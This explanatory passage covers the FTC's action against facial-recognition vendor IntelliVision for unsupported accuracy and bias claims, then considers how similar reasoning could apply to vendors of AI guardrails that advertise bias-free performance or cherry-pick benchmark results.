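Regulators can already act against claims that lack evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, alleging that it had no evidence for its claims that the software had no gender or racial bias and was among the most accurate on the market. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company said it had trained the software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people, and that results from NIST, the US standards agency, undermined the company's claims. The FTC's final order prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy and effectiveness.

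The case concerned facial recognition, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor that advertises a bias-free guardrail without comparing its errors across groups. Outsiders could check IntelliVision's claims against NIST's tests, but guardrails have no official equivalent. A vendor that published only its three best benchmark results would also be harder to pursue, because it would have evidence for each number.
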